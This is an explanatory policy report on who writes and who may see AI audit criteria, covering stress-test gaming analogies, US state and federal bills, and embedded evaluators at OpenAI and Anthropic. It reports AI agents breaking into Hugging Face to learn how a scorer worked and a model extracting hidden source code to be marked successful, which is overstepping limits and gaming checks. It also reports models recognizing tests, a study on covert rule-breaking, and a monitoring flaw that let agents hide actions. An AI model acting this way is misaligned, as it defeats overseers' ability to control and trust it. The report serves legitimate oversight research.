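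Outside researchers at West Virginia University supplied the evidence by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The researchers could do this because the limit was public, the cars were on sale and no contract forbade drivers from measuring the exhaust. After the scandal broke, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests without disclosing what they were, but it kept the limits public.

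### The dispute over bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve's stress tests are a harder case because banks may be able to game the scoring rule itself. Each year the Fed imagines a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. That estimate helps determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. The imagined recession resembles a set of test items, and the models are the scoring rule.

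Publishing such a rule can do damage even when nobody lies. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in loans that would lose 8% in a crisis, and the Fed's model also predicts 8%, or $800 million. The bank then reads the published model and finds another kind of loan for which the model predicts a 5% loss but the bank's own analysts expect 12%. If the bank moves all the money into those loans, it breaks no rules, and its predicted loss falls to $500 million while its real expected loss rises to $1.2 billion.

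The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) expanded what the Fed published about the models, but disclosure remained partial and the argument over it continued. In late 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) went much further and asked for public comment on the models, planned changes to them and a process for disclosing them in future.

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Fed governor Waller (2025) supported the plan to publish the Fed's stress test models. He argued that disclosure would make the Fed more accountable, build confidence that the process is fair and bring in feedback that improves the models. He also thought banks and the public should be able to see how the Fed calculates the results, because those results feed into binding capital requirements. Another governor, Stephen Miran, wrote that the stress test had not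 yet faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment would provide, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, voted against it. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, as in the example above, and to improve their balance sheets around the time of the test. If many banks shifted toward the same assets, the test could create a new danger to the financial system. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and manage risk using the Fed's, so they would all miss the same risks. He noted that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. He also objected that the Fed had published the models before asking whether it should, since publication could not be undone.

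Small modeling choices are worth a lot of money. According to Barr, three of the revised models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion if the Fed had used them in the 2024 or 2025 test. The proposal presented changes to a fourth model as largely offsetting this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal*, also worried that public comment would slow changes to the models. He cited the earlier stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies. Their regulator took more than five years to get its models through public comment and never updated them afterward, and the tests missed the risks that built up before the 2008 financial crisis. He also expected banks to complain only about the parts of a model that raised their capital requirements, so comments would push those requirements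 down. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters agreed with him. In a letter described in ABA Banking Journal's *Congressional Democrats accuse Fed of ‘gutting’ stress tests* (2026), they called unpredictability a key feature of stress testing because real financial shocks come without warning.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on September 30, 2026, despite Barr's opposition. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was 6 to 1. The Fed will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that from 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results. The Fed expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without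 materially changing their total. One provision might make gaming a little harder, because banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year and the Fed will count whichever does more damage.

Nobody knows yet whether Barr's prediction about gaming is right, since the first test under the final rules is due in 2027. But his mechanism is convincing, and it suggests which AI criteria need more care. The Fed's models predict losses that have not happened, so a bank can look for places where the prediction is wrong. A criterion that counts whether volunteers copied a protected file has less of this weakness, because it measures the outcome. A criterion that adds up proxies, such as points for having a content filter and for staff training, is much easier to game, because a developer could collect the easy points without reducing the danger.

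The mortgage precedent is weaker evidence against publishing AI criteria. It shows what can happen when a regulator has to finish a long public process before changing a model. An audit body could publish each new version on the day it takes effect and take comments afterward, so readers would see the text but no one could veto it. Barr himself said in April 2025 that he could support taking the stress test out of binding capital rules, as long as the Fed raised other requirements to compensate. Banks would then have less reason to game the test because less would depend on their scores. That option is less attractive for AI because many audits are meant to decide whether a company may release a model.

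### When the model recognizes the test

An AI model can come to recognize a test without anyone programming it to, unlike Volkswagen's emissions software, which engineers wrote to detect tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of a training method meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. Across a large set of tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

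The trained models also wrote more often in their step-by-step reasoning that someone might be testing them. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced the misbehavior, and they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models that had noticed the test. Their count relies on what the models wrote, so it misses any unwritten recognition of the test.

Published descriptions of tests can also end up in training data, and a model that has read hundreds of evaluation tasks may get better at recognizing the next one. Test owners often mark their files with a unique string so that developers can filter them out of the training text, but this works only if developers do the filtering and nobody copies the task without the string. Publishing a threshold adds little to the risk, because a threshold doesn't show what the test looks like to the model taking it.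 Most of the remedy has to come from testers rather than from limits on publication. They can make the test environment more realistic, and they can report how often the model mentioned being tested, which takes little effort and alerts readers to the problem.

Scoring methods, which this discussion has treated as safe to publish, can become a target when they are kept secret. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the breach, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

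Giving the agents the scoring rule might have removed part of the motive, though METR's finding does not show that OpenAI's agents would then have left Hugging Face alone. The rule defines success, for example "the agent copies the protected file", so an agent that knows it learns what it is supposed to do. The scorer is the program that checks whether this happened, and it may have bugs. An agent that can read or alter the scorer may learn how to be marked as successful without doing the task, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code during METR's tests. Publishing the rule therefore looks right even after the breach, but the live scorer should be kept with the test items, out of the model's reach.

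### A biological-risk evaluation in three layers

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon raise every one of these problems together. They also have the most developed reporting standard. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It is a checklist for what a developer's report should contain. Among other things, a report should:

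- explain which threat the test is about, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability
- show one example question with a response
- give the number of questions and explain how the graders scored them
- name the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active
- give the uncertainty of the results and a human score for comparison
- say how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about them

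STREAM grades only how developers report their tests. A developer could meet every criterion by clearly describing a bad test, but readers would then be able to see that the test was bad.

When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Several developers already share many details with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest redacted audit reports for outsiders and full ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

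The table applies this approach to a hypothetical evaluation with 200 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. "Vetted researchers" are people whose identity and purpose someone has checked and who have agreed to conditions on what they may copy or publish.

| Part | Public | Also for vetted researchers | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A person with basic scientific training tries to produce a known pathogen with the model's help | The general kinds of laboratory work that the questions cover | Named pathogens, and the steps at which amateurs usually fail |
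| Measure | Share of questions answered correctly, with refusals counted as wrong and reported separately | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Threshold | The developer rules out the danger if the score is below 50%, the average for experts | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Test items | One harmless example, and how experts wrote and checked the rest | A large sample without the most hazardous questions, on a secure computer | The full set |
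| Raw results | Number right, wrong and refused, with the uncertainty | The mark for each question, without the model's answer | Complete transcripts |
| Safeguards | Which kinds were active, and how often they held | Permission to test them under an agreement | Working ways around them, and the filters' inner details |

The measure and the threshold can be fully public because no one can learn to do anything dangerous from them. The threat model should be published only in part. Readers need to know whose abilities the test is about to judge whether it covers the danger they worry about, but a list of the steps at which amateurs fail would show an amateur where to concentrate. Transcripts are the most hazardous part to publish because they may contain correct answers that the question's author never wrote down. Ways around the safeguards should stay restricted at least until the developer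 has blocked them.

Suppose the model answers 92 of the 200 questions correctly, or 46%, and the developer announces that it has ruled out the danger. A reader who has seen the public column but none of the test questions can still object. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 53%, so the true score may well be above the threshold. If the report also lists 30 refusals, the reader can calculate that the model got 92 of the other 170 questions right, or 54%, so a user who found a way around the refusals might have a model that outscores the experts.

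Other mistakes cannot be seen from outside. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 questions and the graders marked the model wrong on all of them. Removing those questions raises the score to 92 out of 180, or 51%, and reverses the verdict. Only someone with access to the questions and the expertise to answer them will notice the error. This is why the middle column matters and why a vetted group should include people with no stake in the result. The regulator can also read the transcripts, which might show that many wrong answers were nearly right, or that the model wrote that it was facing a test and then answered badly.

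The weak point of any such scheme is the statement that covers the withheld part. "An independent body has reviewed this evaluation" could mean that someone read every transcript or only skimmed a summary. To be useful, the statement should specify what the reviewers saw, what the developer refused to show them and whether they agree with the verdict. If the developer alone decides what to withhold, it can classify an embarrassing result as hazardous, and readers of the public version won't be able to tell.

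The timing of publication can solve part of this problem. A developer should publish the measure and the threshold before the test begins, because a threshold published with the results may have been chosen to fit them. Hazardous details should start out restricted, since a regulator can release them later but, as Barr said of the bank models, nobody can withdraw them once they are public. When a test owner retires a set of questions, reviewers can release those that are safe, so that outsiders can check old verdicts against the actual questions. Reviewers could release every question from most coding tests, but might release only half from a biological test, where a few should probably never be made public.

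## Who sets the criteria under current laws and bills, and must they be published?

Under current laws, developers write most of the criteria for judging their own models. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish frontier AI frameworks, and from 2028 Illinois will also require annual audits of whether developers follow their frameworks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have government-licensed assessors judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, but it would not require anyone to publish the assessors' metrics in advance. Under two more laws that California passed in 2026, the state will publish criteria for choosing auditors and let the auditors propose how to assess the models. Neither the laws nor the bill guarantees that outsiders can read the measure, the scoring rule and the threshold before an audit begins.

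The audit duties have not started, so there is no evidence of how well they work, but their wording determines what the public will get to see.

### Auditing a developer against its own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. An earlier version would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not include that requirement. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois law as very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires audits.

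The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. From January 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and hire a third-party auditor each year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the risks of using its own models internally. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following the framework, so the company itself writes most of the audit criteria.

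Illinois also leaves the audit methods open. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't identify any. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards. An auditor who followed ISAE 3000 could not accept a vague framework as suitable criteria, but another auditor might choose a less demanding standard, and the developer picks the auditor. The act does forbid the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and it forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result.

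The federal bill, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (text dated July 22, 2026), would require a similar annual compliance audit. The audit would apply to any frontier developer that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test would cover a company that trains powerful models but sells too little to meet the Illinois revenue test.

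Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, after public comment, and review them every year. Illinois has no equivalent. If those requirements included real limits, developers could no longer choose any threshold they liked. But the requirements might only list topics for frameworks to cover, since the bill only requires them to address the subjects it lists.

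### How a weak framework passes

In a hypothetical example, two companies test whether their models could help an amateur with dangerous laboratory work. Both companies use the same 200 questions, on which human experts average 50%.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers extra safeguards | 50% | 90% |
| Promise about timing | Test at least 14 days before release | Test before release |
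| Model's score | 46% | 80% |
| Date of the test | 10 days before release | 1 day before release |
| Audit finding | Deviation from the framework | Substantial compliance |

Company B has kept all its promises, even though its model beats the experts by 30 points and goes on sale without extra safeguards. Company A's model is much less dangerous by this measure, but the company missed its own deadline by four days. In Illinois, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million from Company A for breaking its framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, so the penalty for a four-day delay might be very small, but the law still gives companies a reason to promise less.

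An Illinois auditor who noticed the problem with Company B's threshold would have no obvious place to report it. The act calls for recommendations on how the company can improve its policies and processes "for ensuring compliance," and Company B already complies.

Compliance audits are still useful because they can catch a company that publishes an impressive framework and then ignores it, which no one could detect from reading the framework. And if Company B publishes its 90% threshold, outside experts can point out that it is absurd.

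However, the Illinois act does not clearly require the company to publish that number. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" defining and assessing its thresholds, so Company B could write that it sets thresholds in consultation with experts and reviews them yearly, and keep the 90% in an internal document. The auditor would see the number, because the act grants access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the public might not. The federal bill is similarly loose and would require a framework to include "information relating to" how the developer identifies its thresholds.

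A company can also change its threshold just before a release. Both texts give a developer 30 days after a major change to its framework to publish a justification. If Company A found that its next model scored 55%, it could raise the threshold to 60%, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the release, so an attentive reader might notice the new threshold. A better rule would require companies to publish the change before the release.

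*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a more thorough solution. It distinguishes compliance audits, which compare a company's conduct with its framework, from adequacy audits, which compare the framework with minimum federal standards. The government would write those standards, publish every framework in a public catalog, and require thresholds stated as model behavior or test results. Company B's 90% threshold would then be public, and it would fail an adequacy audit if the federal minimum were lower. Outside organizations might eventually take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

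ARI's plan requires the government to have enough skilled staff to examine every covered developer. Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of employees gives a sense of how many that might take. Congress might prefer to have private organizations judge adequacy, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

### A federal benchmark with privately written metrics

The bill's most demanding provisions cover "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, so Company B could no longer pass simply by following a weak framework.

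An IVO would decide what is adequate by applying a benchmark written by Congress. A developer's precautions must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. One such kind is a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

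Suppose a model brings $2 billion in benefits a year and could contribute to a disaster costing $500 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $50 million and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected annual loss is $2.5 billion and the model fails. Nobody knows how to measure such a probability accurately enough to tell these cases apart, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

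They could also disagree about the benefits. If customers could get nearly the same results from a rival's model, the new model might add only $40 million of value, which is less than even the lower estimate of the expected loss. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all the benefits or only the additional ones. If the benefits already outweigh the risk, it also doesn't require a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk. Accountants would call these criteria unsuitable, because the bill provides far too little detail to apply the benchmark consistently.

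The IVO would supply most of that detail. To get a license, it would submit a plan describing the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, and how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and could set minimum requirements for all assessments. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the IVO's methods became obsolete or it departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work.

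The FRONTIER Act does not require the government or the IVO to publish the plan. Each assessment report must describe the methods used, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Outsiders might therefore learn the metrics after the first assessment, if they are not redacted. Congress could fix this by requiring the Under Secretary to publish each approved plan, without the test items, when granting the license.

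Making the plans public would be a valuable fix, because developers would choose their own IVOs. If one IVO counts all of a model's benefits and another counts only the additional ones, a developer has a reason to hire the first. Public plans would let everyone see the difference. The bill's main protection is that an IVO can lose its license if models it verified fail to meet the benchmark, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The threat of lawsuits would add little, since the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

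The reporting rules are stronger in some respects. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the text before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether they were adequate. If new information undermined a favorable finding, the IVO would have to send a supplemental report within a week. This requirement would work much like the automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues propose.

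But only the regular reports must be published. Supplemental reports and the IVO's opinion on whether the developer's fixes are good enough go to the Under Secretary and the developer. Suppose an IVO publishes a favorable report in January and decides in February that it no longer holds. The government would know and could act, but the developer could leave the January report on its website. The public, including any hospital or insurer relying on that report, might not learn of the reversal until the next regular report in July.

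### California's criteria are for auditors

California has chosen to regulate the assessors. *SB 813* (2026), GovBuddy's copy of the law the governor signed on September 9, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to develop and publish criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

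Applicants under SB 813 would propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, as they would under the federal bill. SB 813 doesn't require the agency to publish these proposals. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarizing its standards and methodologies, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. SB 813 includes rules for redacting published versions of these reports but doesn't require anyone to publish them.

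No developer has to use an IVO. Under the law, an audit that met a standard identified by the state would be relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, but would not settle the case.

An earlier version would have come much closer to creating public audit criteria. As the Assembly committee described it in July, a seven-member commission would have written two kinds of standard for AI systems, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The commission would have reviewed the standards at least once a year and published them, along with the type of system each applied to and the dates it was adopted and last revised. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the standards. The experts due to advise the governor in November will take up the question again.

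The companion law creates a registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must register first. The state will publish each auditor's operating procedure, which must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about its accuracy or reliability. Customers could then compare auditors before hiring one.

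Under AB 1405, the audit report must cover the results, the remedies for any deficiencies and whatever the auditor couldn't assess. But it goes to the audited company, and the law does not require that company to publish it. The public may therefore learn how an auditor works in general without learning what it found.

### Should each state have its own criteria?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. It argued that California was creating official assessors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what an audit should evaluate, and that a state designation might lend credibility to unvalidated methods. Because companies build and sell AI across borders, BSA wanted California to rely on national and international standards and accreditation, such as the work of an international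 committee that has published more than 20 AI standards.

BSA's best point is that SB 813 contains no real test of whether an applicant's metrics are technically sound, so the agency will have to invent one. But BSA weakened its own complaint by welcoming the removal of the provisions under which the state would have written standards. It wants international bodies to write them instead. That would spare companies from meeting different criteria in every state, but it could be slow. The California Chamber of Commerce, which raised similar objections, noted with approval that such bodies develop consensus standards "over many years." Advice on which benchmarks to use can change faster than that, as it did when OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than a year.

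BSA also warned that a voluntary audit might become compulsory in practice if courts could consider it as evidence, and that the law doesn't specify how a standard becomes "identified." The second criticism is fair, since a company can't know in advance which audits a court would consider. The agency's criteria could diverge from international standards, but this risk is smaller than BSA's letter implies because SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing ones as far as practicable.

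### Europe gives the regulator the details

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of models because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the act.

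A signatory to the code must write a framework that states which risks it will accept and why. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must also give the EU's AI Office a model report that documents its tests and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The code also has terms for external evaluators, but these matter more for researchers' access than for who writes the criteria.

The AI Office gets the framework without redactions, but signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Under the code, Company B would still write its own threshold and would have to defend 90% to the AI Office, but a university biologist might never see the number.

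### What may companies withhold?

| Law or bill | Who writes the criteria | What the public gets | What the publisher may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Framework, audit summary and redacted audit report | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Framework, audit summary and redacted audit report | Information on the same grounds, or to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
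| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Congress sets the benchmark; IVO proposes metrics; Under Secretary approves them | Summary and redacted copy of each regular report | Trade secrets, security and safety details, risk-prevention mechanisms and private personal information, as far as reasonably necessary |
| California SB 813 | State, for choosing IVOs; each IVO, for its own assessments | State's criteria for choosing IVOs | In an IVO's annual report, the same kinds of information as in Illinois |
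| California AB 1405 | Auditor, following industry standards where they exist | Auditor's operating procedure | Trade secrets |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Summaries, where necessary for dealing with systemic risk | Details that would undermine safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

AB 1405 allows "reasonable" redactions without requiring an explanation. Illinois, the federal bill and SB 813 require the publisher to describe what kind of information it removed and why, but an explanation such as "to protect cybersecurity" is too vague to show whether a company is hiding an embarrassing result.

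The federal bill's protection for risk-prevention mechanisms is especially broad, because these mechanisms are a large part of what the audit examines. If an auditor found that a company's filter let through 40% of dangerous requests, the company might argue that publishing even this figure would expose the mechanism. A better rule would let companies withhold the method of attack but not the failure rate.

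Regulators should at least be able to see what the public can't, but under the Illinois act the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and the state's right to request the report is subject to the same redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports the state has from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected it to have them sometimes. But the act gives the state no clear right to demand one, so an Illinois official who suspected that a redaction was hiding a serious problem might have to rely on the company's explanation.

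The federal bill provides a better check on redactions. The Under Secretary could read the full IVO report, and the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could request a review of any redaction they considered excessive. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified. Researchers and journalists could not request a review, and the bill exempts the report from freedom-of-information requests.

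In a June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quoted, Anthropic suggested that an independent evaluator should read a developer's full risk report and publish a review of it. The review would cover whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and how much they mattered. This would give readers the opinion of someone who has seen the redacted text but did not write it. The same check would work for audit reports, provided that the auditor, not the developer, makes the final decision about what the review says.

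### Has the US government blocked releases?

ARI's blueprint claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." If true, this is the most extreme case of secret criteria, since a developer would have to meet a standard that neither it nor the public could read. But the claim is unconfirmed and includes no model, agency or date.

The confirmed practice is voluntary testing by government institutes, which has led developers to fix some problems before release. A company may well delay a launch to make such a fix. This is not a government veto, although outsiders could find it hard to tell a voluntary delay from one that officials pressed for in private. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

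The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, through an open procedure. The order would have to describe the restrictions, the basis for them and the conditions for lifting them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, who backs the bill, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

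That would be much better than leaving the criteria unspecified, but it would not specify them fully. If the Secretary had already published methods for judging such a risk, the decision would have to include a technical assessment based on them, but the provision doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. Companies and researchers might see the reasoning only after an order was issued. That is understandable in an emergency, but it makes it harder to prepare for an order.

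### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. If Congress passed the July version, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits, independent verification or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. SB 813 and AB 1405 are not on the list, and they might survive because they mainly regulate auditors.

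The usual argument for a single federal law is that developers should not have to follow different rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Skadden, describes the state laws as an "emerging patchwork." So far, though, the three frontier laws differ little, and the main extra burden is the Illinois audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls their definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard.

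Congress could also avoid duplication without overriding the states. The Illinois act already lets a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard, if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter and includes independent audits. ARI similarly proposes that complying with federal rules should count as complying with state rules that are no more demanding, while states remain free to set stricter ones.

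States' freedom to require more publication of audit criteria is worth keeping. The federal bill would make a large improvement by replacing a check on the company's own promises with a real judgment of adequacy. But it would leave the IVOs' plans unpublished, and it would probably stop states from making developers publish the metrics behind their assessments.

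## What may assessors working inside AI companies see and publish?

While legislators were deciding who may audit AI companies, two of those companies began letting assessors work inside them. Embedded assessors have access to internal systems and can observe a model during development, whereas other assessors mostly test a nearly finished product. The companies negotiate the terms with each assessor, so how much the public learns depends largely on contracts.

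The arrangements grew out of two promises. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same day to match him and promised "employee-like access." Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence."

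The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed at the end of that month, made independent evaluation one of four safety measures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarizes the clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is a page long and doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could probably satisfy it with either a two-week review of one document or a permanent team. Altman's promise is much harder to meet than the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its own agreements in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord.

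### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation that summer had already shown how useful inside access is and how a company can limit it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine what had happened. The planned two days on site grew to six over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

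Three people working for six days had at most 18 working days between them, far too little time to read the material. The researchers wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents," whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI also supplied about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for automated use of its models, so the investigators depended on the company they were investigating for computing as well as evidence and time.

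OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Here the evaluators themselves admitted to being cautious, whereas the account from California was secondhand. Their admission doesn't show that they dropped or softened any particular finding.

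METR and Redwood also piloted embedded work at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

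OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators were not free to disclose any redactions. OpenAI says it has patched every monitoring vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

### The dispute over editorial control

On September 18, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the work as evaluating models, red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Embedded evaluators were to have access comparable to an employee's, but Anthropic was still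 working out many of the details and noted that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent." The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and an evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. The letter also called for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. It had more than 200 signatures by October.

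The letter's conditions allow fees as long as the payments don't depend on the results. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The condition about other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it earns its money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, can meet all three conditions more easily. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's three minimum conditions would not cover such ties.

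Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having employees observe the evaluators as they worked, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

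Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of any report. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot did not follow that practice.

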